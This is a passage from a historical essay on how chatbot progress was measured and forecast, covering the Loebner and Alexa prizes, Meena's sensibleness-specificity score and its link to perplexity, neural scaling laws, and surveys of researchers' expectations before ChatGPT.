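Luck also affected who won. Wilcox recalls that in 2010 a bug made Suzette spend a whole round repeating whatever the judge typed. Suzette still won, because a judge in a later round mistook it for the human, who was trying to seem inhuman. In 2012 one judge kept pressing the return key to space out the text, and Wilcox's chatbot treated every blank line as a new message and kept talking. Cleverbot failed to qualify that year because it repeatedly crashed.

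### Springs and wings

After the 1991 contest, its director, the psychologist Robert Epstein, said it had taught him that chatbots had hardly improved in the 25 years since ELIZA. Shieber thought this conclusion was mistaken, and his explanation is the best account from the period of what the contest could measure.

Shieber compared two prizes for human-powered flight, the first of which was real. In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a half-mile figure of eight, and a team led by Paul MacCready won the prize in 1977. He argued that this prize worked because it had a clear purpose and the task was just beyond existing technology.

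The second prize was imaginary, an annual award for the highest human-powered flight, first offered in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the airfoil in a year, so everyone comes back with bigger springs. After 25 years the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress in human-powered flight. Leonardo has meanwhile been studying anatomy and the flight of birds. This kind of work will eventually matter, but it doesn't help anyone jump higher.

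Shieber thought AI was at a similar stage. Serious researchers had no reason to spend time on the contest, so its results were little evidence of their progress. He expected the many small results of ordinary research to lead to a dramatic demonstration "at an unpredictable time in the future". He suggested using the money to reward important discoveries instead, even if they brought no immediate advantage in a Turing test.

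Loebner replied that contestants were free to work on long-term ideas because the prize was guaranteed to be offered every year. He also thought that research on springs might have had unexpected benefits, such as a more comfortable ride for Mozart, who complained about the mail coach to Vienna in 1781. Nobody had formally tried Turing's test before, he pointed out, and running it had raised practical questions that philosophers had not asked. He said Shieber's own article showed that the contest was advancing the study of the test.

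Loebner had a point about the test, since the problems Shieber identified with restricted topics and naive judges were useful lessons for designing a better one. But Loebner also expected his contest to measure the state of the art in AI, and Shieber was right that it could not. A prize of a few thousand dollars could not pay for long-term research, and a hobbyist could win it with a program written over several years. Weintraub won the second contest in 1992 with the same strategy he had used in the first. Shieber's article had not yet appeared, and he added a postscript saying that bigger springs had prevailed.

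Marvin Minsky was blunter, calling the prize a publicity stunt that did nothing for the field. In 1995 he offered a reward to anyone who could get Loebner to stop it, and Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor. Shieber's criticism went further than Minsky's doubt that the contest was worth holding, because it implied that the scores could stay flat for decades while the relevant science advanced.

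The flight comparison shows that a flat contest record is weak evidence of slow progress, but the comparison is not evidence of fast progress either. Four centuries separated Leonardo from the first aeroplanes, and nobody watching the spring-jumpers in 1517 could have known whether the wait would be twenty years or five hundred. Anyone could use the same comparison to excuse a field that really was stuck. To tell a stuck field from one making progress, an observer needed a measure independent of the contest. Shieber mentioned several that language researchers were already using on narrower tasks, including perplexity.

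### The Alexa Prize

Amazon began a better-funded contest in 2016. University teams built "socialbots" that talked aloud with users of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and the best teams reached a judged final. Amazon offered a $1 million grand prize for a bot that could hold a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes and earn a rating of at least 4.0 out of 5. This was not a Turing test, because the bots did not have to pretend to be human, and both targets, length and rating, were measured on a scale.

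| Year | Winner | Average rating (target 4.0) | Average length (target 20:00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sounding Board, University of Washington | 3.17 | 10:22 |
| 2018 | Gunrock, University of California, Davis | 3.1 | 9:59 |
| 2020 | Emora, Emory University | 3.81 | — |
| 2021 | Alquist, Czech Technical University | 3.28 | 14:14 |
| 2023 | GauchoChat, University of California, Santa Barbara | — | — |

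No team won the grand prize, including in 2023, when ChatGPT was already available to the public.

These results would not have supported a forecast. The rating fell slightly from 2017 to 2018, so a straight line through those two points would never have reached 4.0. A line from 2017 to 2020 would have reached it within a year, and one from 2017 to 2021 would have reached it in about 2047. Conversation length, measured in the same finals, would have reached its target in about 2027. Each final had different judges and only a few bots, and ratings of how engaging a conversation is depend heavily on taste, so noise could hide small gains even on a graded measure.

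The design of the bots is another reason for caution. Most combined handwritten dialogue with machine learning. A typical system converted speech to text, then used trained classifiers to estimate the topic and what the user wanted. A dialogue manager chose a module for that topic, such as films, sport or news. The module usually followed a conversation plan that students had written, and filled the gaps with facts or headlines from a database. Sounding Board, for example, drew much of its material from news and online discussions. By 2021 some teams had added a neural network that generated new replies, but Alquist used one mainly when a user said something its team had not planned for.

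This was a reasonable way to build a product for the public. Handwritten dialogue is predictable and rarely offends anyone, while neural chatbots of the time often contradicted themselves. In June 2020, a few months before Mitsuku faced a neural chatbot in a public match, the Pandorabots executive whom Link interviewed gave the same reason for avoiding them. The executive added that they were too expensive to build. But a better neural network improves a hybrid only in the parts of the conversation that its designers assign to it. The scores mostly reflected how well students could plan conversations, so a rapid improvement in language models might have had little effect on them.

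### Dmitry Brant's explanation

In February 2018, about three months after Amazon announced its first contest winner, Dmitry Brant looked back at the Loebner Prize in *The dead dream of chatbots* (2018). He had read transcripts from the contest years before, and in newer ones he found no improvement except a larger stock of catch-all replies. He described the best entrants of 2017 as still "comically robotic" and concluded that the dream of chatbots had died in the mid-2010s.

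Brant mainly blamed a lack of corporate support. Nobody had found a good business use for chatbots, so hobbyists did the work. If a company like Google or Amazon had backed the technology, he wrote, there might have been "an advancement or two by now". He also blamed AIML, which he considered unreadable and unmaintainable. A harder problem was that human-like conversation required an understanding of language, context and psychology. He thought even the neural networks and deep learning of the day probably could not provide this, and that it would take "a quantum leap in AI technology".

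Brant got some facts wrong. He wrote that no judge had ever taken a Loebner chatbot for a human, although five did in 1991 and three in 2008. He also said that all the recent winners used AIML, but Wilcox's three chatbots, which won four times between 2010 and 2015, used ChatScript. He did not mention Amazon's contest, which was already funding research on open-ended conversation, perhaps because he had set aside voice assistants such as Alexa as a different kind of technology.

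His diagnosis was better than these errors suggest. He was right that large companies would be important, since training language models takes far more computing power than a hobbyist can afford. He also predicted that the first convincing chatbot would be a more generally intelligent machine that could converse as a by-product. That is a fair description of a language model, which learns to converse largely by learning to predict text of every kind.

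But he was wrong about deep learning, and he could not have learned this from the Loebner Prize. The transcripts he read came from programs made mostly of handwritten rules. They were good evidence that another ten thousand rules would not produce a convincing conversation, but he could learn almost nothing from them about what a neural network might do.

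## Neural chatbots and a measure that tracked their progress, 2015 to 2020

Three years before Brant declared the dream of chatbots dead, two Google researchers built a chatbot without writing any of its replies. The chatbot in *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) used a neural network, which is in effect a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer gives the network an example, compares its prediction with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more probable. After millions of examples, the network can make reasonable predictions about text it has not seen.

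### Learning to reply from examples

Vinyals and Le's network reads a line of dialogue one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, updating a list of numbers that summarises the line so far. At the end of the line, it predicts the reply, also token by token. During training, it learns from the real reply. A live conversation has no real reply to supply, so the program picks the most probable first token, feeds it back into the network to get the second, and continues until the network predicts the end of the reply.

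Researchers call a chatbot end-to-end when one network covers every step from the user's message to the answer. Improving a rule-based chatbot means guessing what users will type and writing more rules, but developers can improve an end-to-end chatbot by giving it more text or more parameters.

Vinyals and Le trained one version on chats from a computer helpdesk and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, treating each sentence as a reply to the one before. The film version could answer questions that did not appear in its training data. It correctly answered that cats cannot fly, and it called Cleopatra "very regal". It also answered that spiders have three legs and that ten minus two is seventy-two. It claimed to be a lawyer when asked for its job and a doctor when asked what it did.

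Four judges compared the neural network's answers to 200 questions with Cleverbot's. At least three of them preferred the network's answer on 97 questions and Cleverbot's on 60, and the rest were ties or disagreements. On film subtitles, the network had a perplexity of 17, against 28 for a model that counted sequences of up to five words.

*The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents* (2018) treats this paper as the turning point for the field. Vinyals and Le were more cautious. They had trained the network to predict the next line, but people talk to exchange information over a longer period, and nothing in the method kept the network's answers consistent. They did not think the method could solve dialogue as it stood, and expected that realistic conversation might require "substantial modifications". They also considered finding a good, quick measure of conversation quality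 an open problem.

### Why researchers distrusted automatic scores

Many researchers had borrowed a measure called BLEU from machine translation. BLEU counts how many of the short word sequences in a machine's output also occur in a reference text written by a person, and deducts points if the output is too short. It can give a good chatbot reply a low score, because two good replies to a remark may share no words, while two good translations of a sentence usually share many.

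*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests seeing a film. In the recorded conversation, the friend refuses and wants to do something active. A chatbot that accepts and mentions a new film about Turing has given a good answer, but its BLEU score is zero.

To test how much this mattered, they asked 25 volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5. The replies came from several chatbots and from people, in conversations from Twitter and a technical help channel for the Ubuntu operating system. The automatic scores matched the human ratings poorly. On Twitter, the best of them, a version of BLEU that uses one- and two-word sequences, had a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On the Ubuntu conversations, its correlation was 0.04. The raters largely agreed with one another about which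 replies were good. When the researchers split them into two random groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95.

Liu and colleagues did not test perplexity. Perplexity describes a model's predictions over a whole text, so it gives no score for a single reply, and it does not apply to chatbots that retrieve stored sentences. But two months later, *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) listed perplexity alongside BLEU and cited the study by Liu and colleagues as evidence that such measures correlate very weakly with human judgement. A reader who followed the field's papers could easily have concluded that somebody had tested perplexity and found it useless.

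### Meena

In 2017 another group at Google introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all later language models. Vinyals and Le's network had to compress all the earlier text into one running summary. A transformer has direct access to all the earlier tokens and weights them by their estimated relevance to the next prediction. It can also process the tokens of a training text in parallel, which makes training on very large collections practical.

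*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a chatbot that Google built with a variant of the transformer and announced in January 2020. The researchers wanted to know whether a chatbot needed extra components, such as the dialogue managers in Amazon's contest, or whether a bigger network and more data would be enough. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations to predict each message from up to seven preceding ones. Training took 30 days on 2,048 processor cores. To answer a user, Meena generated 20 candidate replies and chose the one it gave the highest probability.

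The team also devised a human rating, the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). A judge reads each reply and answers up to two questions:

1. Does the reply make sense in context? Anything confusing, illogical or factually wrong fails.
2. If it makes sense, is it specific to this context? "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other remarks. A reply that mentions Roger Federer is specific.

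SSA is the average of the percentage of replies that are sensible and the percentage that are specific. A reply that makes no sense counts as unspecific.

The second question is meant to catch evasive replies. The researchers built a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of conversations, judges found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. But none of the trivial program's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, while DialoGPT's was 51%. The contest entrants who relied on vague replies would have lost points in the same way.

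For the main results, people chatted with each program for 14 to 28 turns about anything they liked. They knew they were talking to a chatbot.

| Partner | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce (Microsoft, in Mandarin) | 45% | 17% | 31% |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% |
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| Meena, basic version | — | — | 72% |
| Meena, full version | — | — | 79% |
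| Humans | 97% | 75% | 86% |

SSA is a graded measure, since a chatbot loses credit only for the replies that fail.

The most useful result for forecasting came from comparing versions of Meena. The team trained versions with different numbers of layers, lengths of training and other settings, then measured the perplexity and SSA of each. Versions with lower perplexity had higher SSA. In a linear fit, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA (R² = 0.93), and for 94% on the fixed set of 1,477 conversations. The strong correlation surprised the researchers, who knew of Liu and colleagues' results for BLEU.

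### A forecast with a condition

Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that the human score of 86% was "potentially within reach" if they could lower perplexity further. This forecast had no date, but it included a measure, a target and a condition, which few of the predictions since 1950 had done. The relationship between perplexity and the score was close to a straight line over the range they had tested, but they did not know whether it would continue at lower perplexities.

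Jonathan Mugan, principal scientist at the AI company DeUmbra, made the opposite forecast. He told The National in early 2020, "I don't believe that conversation can be solved with more data." He accepted that machine translation had largely succeeded without understanding the text, but he thought conversation was different because a good reply depends on knowledge of the world. A program might acquire that knowledge, he thought, by learning to act in realistic video games. His argument gave a reason why the trend might stop. The Meena experiment had shown no sign of this so far, but it could not rule it out.

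Even if the line continued, an SSA of 86% would not amount to passing a Turing test. The human participants lost most of their points for being unspecific, which is normal in small talk. A chatbot with 90% sensible replies and 82% specific ones would match their SSA, but one in ten of its replies would make no sense, and an attentive judge would notice. The researchers also acknowledged that SSA left out qualities such as humour, empathy and deep reasoning, and that 28 turns might be too short to test a chatbot's memory.

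Factors other than perplexity also affected the score. The basic and full versions of Meena had the same underlying network, but a change in how the program sampled its candidate replies raised SSA from 72% to 74%, and a handwritten rule that discarded repetitive candidates then raised it to 79%. Before that rule, about a third of conversations contained repetition towards the end. These two simple fixes closed half the gap between the basic version and the human score, and a forecaster who watched only perplexity would have missed them.

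### How good was the evidence?

The Register (2020) suggested taking the results "with a massive pinch of salt", because Google had invented the score on which it came first. Steve Worswick, Mitsuku's creator, made the same complaint in *Improving the Turing Test to make better chatbots* (2020), a thread on a hobbyists' forum. He said people on such forums usually laughed off anyone who announced a wonderful chatbot and wouldn't let others try it. He hoped Meena was genuine but reserved judgement, since chatbots had "progressed little since the ELIZA days". In a later post he wrote that he fully expected Google to be able to build a better chatbot than the one he had made for fun in his spare time.

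In the forum discussion *A chatbot 30% better than Mitsuku*, another builder objected that perplexity had never been a great measure for neural chatbots. This reasonably summarized what the field believed, but the new experiment was evidence against that belief.

Facebook researchers made more detailed criticisms when they published their own chatbot, BlenderBot, later in 2020. In *Recipes for Building an Open-Domain Chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2021) pointed out that Google had not released the model, the fixed set of test conversations or the wording of the questions to judges. They also wrote that Google employees had conducted the conversations and knew which chatbot they were talking to, citing greetings such as "Hi Meena!" in some of the logs.

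Adiwardana and colleagues used two procedures to evaluate the chatbots. Paid online workers chatted with Meena, Cleverbot and DialoGPT and labelled the replies. Google volunteers chatted with Mitsuku and XiaoIce, and separate workers labelled those conversations. The volunteers used the free web version of Mitsuku, not the version that had won the Loebner Prize five times. The 23-point gap between Meena and Mitsuku could therefore partly reflect differences in procedure.

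These problems weaken the link between perplexity and SSA less. That link was found by testing versions of one chatbot with the same procedure, so a general bias in Meena's favour would have raised all their scores without ordering them by perplexity. The more serious weaknesses are that outsiders could not repeat the experiment and that it covered only one family of models with the same training data.

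### The scaling laws

Meena's results gave forecasters a way to get from perplexity to conversation quality. In the same month, researchers at OpenAI published a way to get from computing power to perplexity. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured each model's loss, which is the natural logarithm of its perplexity. For a model with N parameters and plenty of training data, they found

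loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

This is a power law, which means that multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. For the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of about 10. For a model ten times larger it predicts a loss of 1.93 and a perplexity of about 6.9. (These figures are not comparable with Meena's perplexity of 10.2, because the two teams used different texts and vocabularies.)

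Similar laws held for data and computing power. If developers used ten times as much computing power in the most efficient way, they could expect the loss to fall by about 11%. The returns diminished, since each further 11% reduction required ten times as much computing power as the one before. But they were predictable, and the trend with computing power held over eight orders of magnitude.

Details of the network's design had little effect on the loss. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 altered it only slightly. Many earlier forecasters had only assumed that more computing power could bring progress without new ideas. Kaplan and colleagues now had evidence for this, at least as measured by loss.

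They advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to train bigger models. With ten times the computing power, the best model would be about 5.4 times larger and need only about 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts that this advice encouraged the building of very large models such as GPT-3. Researchers at DeepMind revised the advice in 2022, in work known as Chinchilla, and gave more weight to data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters. The teams disagreed about how best to divide computing power between model size and data, but both found that loss fell smoothly as computing power increased.

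Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their scaling laws and could not say exactly when to trust them. They calculated that their equations would contradict each other at a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so the trend had to break by then. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats a scaling law as a local description of a set of experiments, with a slope that can differ under other conditions.

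A larger unknown was whether models with lower loss would be more useful. Kaplan and colleagues recommended investigating whether they performed better on language tasks, and warned that smooth improvement "can mask major qualitative improvements". They compared this to economic growth, which can be steady overall without indicating which technologies will appear.

For conversation, Meena's results filled part of this gap. By the end of January 2020, a forecaster could have argued that more computing power would lower perplexity, that lower perplexity would raise SSA, and that developers therefore had a good chance of reaching human-level SSA without a new idea. But either trend might have stopped, and the argument gave no date because neither paper predicted how quickly companies would increase their spending.

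### BlenderBot and the Bot Battle

BlenderBot soon complicated the argument. To build it, Roller and colleagues trained transformers on 1.5 billion comments from the discussion site Reddit, then on smaller collections of conversations that displayed personality, knowledge and empathy. Judges compared pairs of conversations, one from each chatbot. They said they would rather talk to the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot than to Meena 75% of the time, and that BlenderBot sounded more human 65% of the time.

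The BlenderBot with 9.4 billion parameters had a lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion version, 8.6 against 9.0, but judges found the smaller one more engaging in 56% of direct comparisons. The way a program selected its words could matter far more. When the researchers set a minimum length for replies without changing the network, judges preferred the longer replies by 83% to 17%.

These results show that perplexity is a poor guide to small differences between chatbots. They don't overturn the Meena result, because the two BlenderBots were close in perplexity and the judges rated how engaging the chatbots were rather than their SSA. Roller and colleagues did not believe they were close to solving open-ended conversation. Burtsev and Logacheva (2020), in *Conversational Intelligence Challenge*, also judged that transformers had had only moderate success in chatbots without a specific task.

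In October 2020 Pandorabots ran a contest called Bot Battle between its own chatbot, Kuki (formerly Mitsuku), and BlenderBot. It streamed the two programs talking to each other around the clock for two weeks, and viewers voted for the one with the more human-like conversation. Kuki had 79% of about 15,000 votes when BBC News' *Robot Bores* covered the event. VentureBeat also reported 79% as the final result, while Vice reported 78%.

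Neither program did well. BlenderBot called Hitler a "great man", claimed to have killed many people, and kept bringing up someone named Lucy. Kuki steered the conversation back to familiar subjects and repeated its jokes. The BBC's reporter thought neither could have fooled anyone.

Worswick told the BBC he was "pleasantly surprised" that Kuki was holding its own. He preferred handwritten rules, which had taken him 15 years, and thought Reddit and Twitter "may not be the best place to get an education". BlenderBot's remarks about Hitler supported this view. Worswick also complained again that Google would not let anyone talk to Meena. Pandorabots' *About Kuki’s Design and Technical Implementation* explains that Kuki could remember details about an individual user, but a human supervisor had to approve anything it learned before it was used with everyone.

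The contest was an unfair comparison of methods. Pandorabots, which owned Kuki, ran it without Facebook's approval and gave BlenderBot's avatar a cap reading "Make Facebook Great Again". It also used a small version of BlenderBot, because running the large one would have cost $20,000. In Roller and colleagues' tests, judges had preferred the version with 2.7 billion parameters to one with 90 million.

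Pandorabots' chief executive, Lauren Kunze, said the real aim was to get the industry to agree on a common way of evaluating chatbots. She had a good case, since Google's and Facebook's chatbots had each won on their own company's measure. But even a fair vote would have compared two programs at a single date. A forecaster needed results from several sizes of model to estimate what a neural chatbot could do with a hundred times the computing power, and Pandorabots had tested only one size.

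## What language researchers expected, 2016 to 2022

Unlike Meena's developers, most language researchers never published a forecast. The remaining evidence of what researchers expected comes from surveys, interviews conducted years later, and articles by people who tried the early models and were unimpressed.

### The 2016 panel

In May and June 2016, a year before the transformer appeared, AI Impacts and several academics surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports 352 responses from the 1,634 researchers contacted. The respondents worked across machine learning, not only on language.

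Survey respondents estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Several involved language, though none was a Turing test. One was writing a high-school history essay that would earn top marks and pass plagiarism detectors, on a question such as how whaling affected the industrial revolution. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year, whether or not it chose to try. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen milestones, so only 42 considered the essay.

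Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) shows that these two ways of asking the question produced different answers. For the essay, the first group's median was a 50% chance within seven years, or by 2023. The second group's median was a 25% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within twenty, or by 2036. Grace and her co-authors fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 9.6 years, which they published as "by 2026".

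In early 2023 two people checked the milestones against events. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, used the first group's dates and called the panel's accuracy "mind-boggling". The panel had given 2023 as the date for the essay milestone, and he judged that AI reached it that year. Patrick Levermore (2023), who scored the same group's forecasts, thought the panel had expected about nine milestones by then and judged that ten had happened, not including the essay.

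Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The panel scored 0.21. It would have scored 0.27 if all its dates had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if they had been closer by the same factor.

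The panel's score of about 0.21 is good but not extraordinary. Ten of the 32 milestones had happened, so someone who gave each a 31% chance would have scored about the same. Nobody knew that share in advance, and Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down was somewhat unfair to the panel. But the result suggests respondents were better at judging the overall pace of AI than at judging which abilities would come first. They did know something about the order, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their dates among the milestones.

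Levermore found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the panel expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. In Alexander's grading, six milestones arrived early, and five of those involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering two kinds of difficult question, and explaining a computer's moves in a game. The overdue milestones included several games, such as StarCraft and Angry Birds, as well as folding laundry. The panel had given a 90% chance that AI would beat the best human Angry Birds players by 2022. The two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so a forecaster who knew only that the panel was accurate on average would still have expected language gains too late.

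### From the transformer to GPT-3

Quanta Magazine later interviewed 19 current and former natural language processing (NLP) researchers about the years that followed. NLP is the field concerned with getting computers to handle human language. Because the researchers now know the outcome, they may remember their doubts or their foresight as clearer than they were. Still, many of them admit they were wrong, and they had little reason to make that up.

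Few recognised the transformer's importance in 2017. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University attended a workshop where one of its inventors stressed how little the design owed to any knowledge of language. She recalls that the audience's main reaction was "This is all just hacks." Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, was on a team that considered working on transformers and decided they were "a flash in the pan". Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model for language, but he had not realised that a wrong model could do amazing things with enough data.

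The following year Google released BERT, a transformer that broke records on many of the field's benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, helped run one of the public rankings and had to check results before they appeared. He noticed that more and more of the best results came from "old or simple ideas scaled up". Most of his colleagues assumed that transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs, but Bowman concluded that their progress would depend mainly on scale. Anyone could look up the scores, but Bowman examined the submissions one by one, so he could see what had produced each improvement.

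Others also seemed to be growing more optimistic. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 296 machine-learning researchers, most of them in autumn 2019. The respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a best-selling novel by 2034. The 2016 panel's answer had been 2049 in the original analysis and 2059 in the one Zhang and colleagues used. They thought the transformer might explain the change, but they had also reworded many questions, so the comparison is uncertain.

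In June 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access and tried it on the tasks his recent doctoral students had worked on. He thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month, and describes the experience as a "career-existential crisis". Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, gave GPT-3 some logic questions he expected it to fail, to show his research group that it had only memorised its impressive answers. After several attempts he had to admit to the group that it was "definitely much more than a party trick".

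Potts's experiment is a good example of how to test a belief, because he chose questions he thought the model would get wrong and reported the result when it got them right. The result removed one reason for expecting little of the next model, though it didn't show how good that model would be.

### The octopus argument

Other researchers were arguing about whether a language model could understand anything. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment. Two people live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages usually follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It handles small talk well. But when the islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how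 to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as an object or a speaker's intention. A language model's training text contains only the words, so they concluded that a model trained on text alone could not learn meaning. Bender told Quanta Magazine that she and Koller had hoped a peer-reviewed paper would end an argument she kept having on Twitter, but "it did not put an end to it." Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, wrote a rebuttal as long as the paper.

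The argument contains a claim about understanding and a claim about behaviour, and one could be true even if the other is false. Chatbots can now give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the octopus example predicted poorly what they would be able to say. One reason is that the octopus read only two people's messages, while a modern language model learns from an enormous range of text, including a great deal about bears. But someone who thinks that real understanding requires contact with the world can accept this and still deny that the chatbot understands its advice. This claim about understanding may be right, but it does not predict how well a machine will converse.

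Bender has not changed her mind. She calls chatbots "synthetic text-extruding machines" and thinks trying to use them as complete solutions is a dead end.

### Predictions from single failures

GPT-3 also made many foolish mistakes, and critics published them. In January 2022, the economist Gary Smith asked it whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. One answer was that it was safe because "the spiral stairs curve outwards". Another was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" Smith wrote that such algorithms "literally do not know what any of the words in the question mean".

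In March Smith tried again, and GPT-3 twice advised against it. He had read that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors, and concluded that they were correcting the model's answers by hand. OpenAI denied this. The contractors had helped produce examples and ratings for training an improved version, InstructGPT. Smith later accepted that he was wrong. The improvement probably came from the new version, with some help from chance, because GPT-3 chose its words partly at random and had answered correctly once in four attempts in January.

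Smith mistook evidence of rapid progress for cheating. But he still found failures in March. When asked whether holding your feet would help you run faster, the new version replied that there was no guarantee but it was "worth a try!" He maintained that such programs did not understand the world and that nobody should rely on them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of neural networks, had tested GPT-3 in 2020 with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In one story, a host wants to serve dinner in the living room, but the table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 suggested removing the door, then cutting it in half with a table saw. In another, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and GPT-3 continued with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. When Smith tried these stories in March 2022, the newer version suggested serving dinner in the dining room,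 which is sensible but not what the host wanted. It also wrote that the cigarette made the lemonade taste worse.

These answers do not refute Marcus and Davis, who complained that GPT-3 was unreliable and that nobody could know in advance which questions it would get right. A later model could answer all their examples correctly and still be unreliable elsewhere. They were mainly describing GPT-3, and readers who took the description as a forecast were assuming that the next model would be much the same.

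In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in *The Economist* asking GPT-3 nonsensical questions, such as the record time for walking across the English Channel, for which it supplied an answer. He called it "cluelessly clueless" because it was unaware of its own ignorance. Later models such as GPT-4 usually point out that nobody can walk across the Channel. Hofstadter had long thought that AI resembling a human mind was hundreds of years away, but by 2023 he had abandoned that view. In an interview quoted by the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, he said that the accelerating progress had "completely caught me off guard".

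In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object lying on it. He believed that no text explained this. Within about a year, chatbots could answer questions about it correctly. LeCun may have been right that people rarely write down anything so obvious, but a model can combine what it has learned from many passages about tables, trays and moving objects. He still makes the much broader claim that text alone will not lead to human-level intelligence.

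A single failure is weak evidence about the next model unless there is a reason to expect the failure to persist. LeCun gave such a reason, but it turned out to be wrong. Comparing successive models is more useful. Yejin Choi, who studied common-sense knowledge in language models, told Quanta Magazine that GPT-2's output had been "near zero" in quality, while about two-thirds of GPT-3's was good. A critic who looked only at GPT-3 could have found many bad examples without noticing the improvement.

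### What NLP researchers rejected in 2022

By 2022 the argument over scaling had become so bitter that a group of researchers surveyed their colleagues' views. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) describes the survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran in May and June, about six months before ChatGPT's release. The results cover 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met that condition. Respondents chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree" for each statement. They also guessed what share of the field would agree.

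The most striking result concerned scaling. Only 17% agreed with the statement, while the average guess was 47%, the largest gap in the survey. It is easy to read this as a vote against the method that was about to produce ChatGPT, but the statement was extremely strong. It had three parts:

- The available computing power and data would be whatever "could come to exist this century".
- The method would be "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques".
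- This would be enough "to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP".

Someone who expected a superb English chatbot by the end of the year could still have answered "no", because one important exception was enough to justify that answer. They might have doubted, for example, that scaling would ever produce reliable translation for a language with few written texts. Answering "yes" did not mean predicting ChatGPT either, since the question allowed the rest of the century for the result.

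Half the respondents agreed with a similar statement about linguistic structure, that explicit representations based on linguistic theory, such as diagrams of grammar or meaning, would be necessary to solve "some important real-world problems or applications in NLP". Large language models are not built with such diagrams, and ChatGPT showed that fluent conversation does not require them, but respondents might have had other applications in mind. Since 83% rejected the statement about scaling and only 50% endorsed this one, at least about a third must have thought that scaling would not be enough without also thinking that linguistic theory was necessary.

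Other answers make the field look less dismissive. Just over half of respondents (51%) said a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 57% thought recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, a term the survey left undefined.

In one of the survey's clearer forecasts, 61% of respondents thought that by 2030 at least one of the five most-cited systems would probably take clear inspiration from specific results in linguistics or cognitive science from the previous fifty years. This surprised Michael and colleagues, who thought the most-cited systems of 2022 did not meet that standard.

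The sample probably differed from the field as a whole. The organisers recruited partly through Twitter, 58% of respondents were in the United States, and 73% worked in universities. Liam Dugan, who was about to study language models for his doctorate, filled in the survey at his first conference. He remembers thinking "They sound like nutcases" when he read the statements about scaling and general intelligence.

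### The 2022 panel

AI Impacts repeated its survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022, and 738 people responded, 17% of those contacted (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later.

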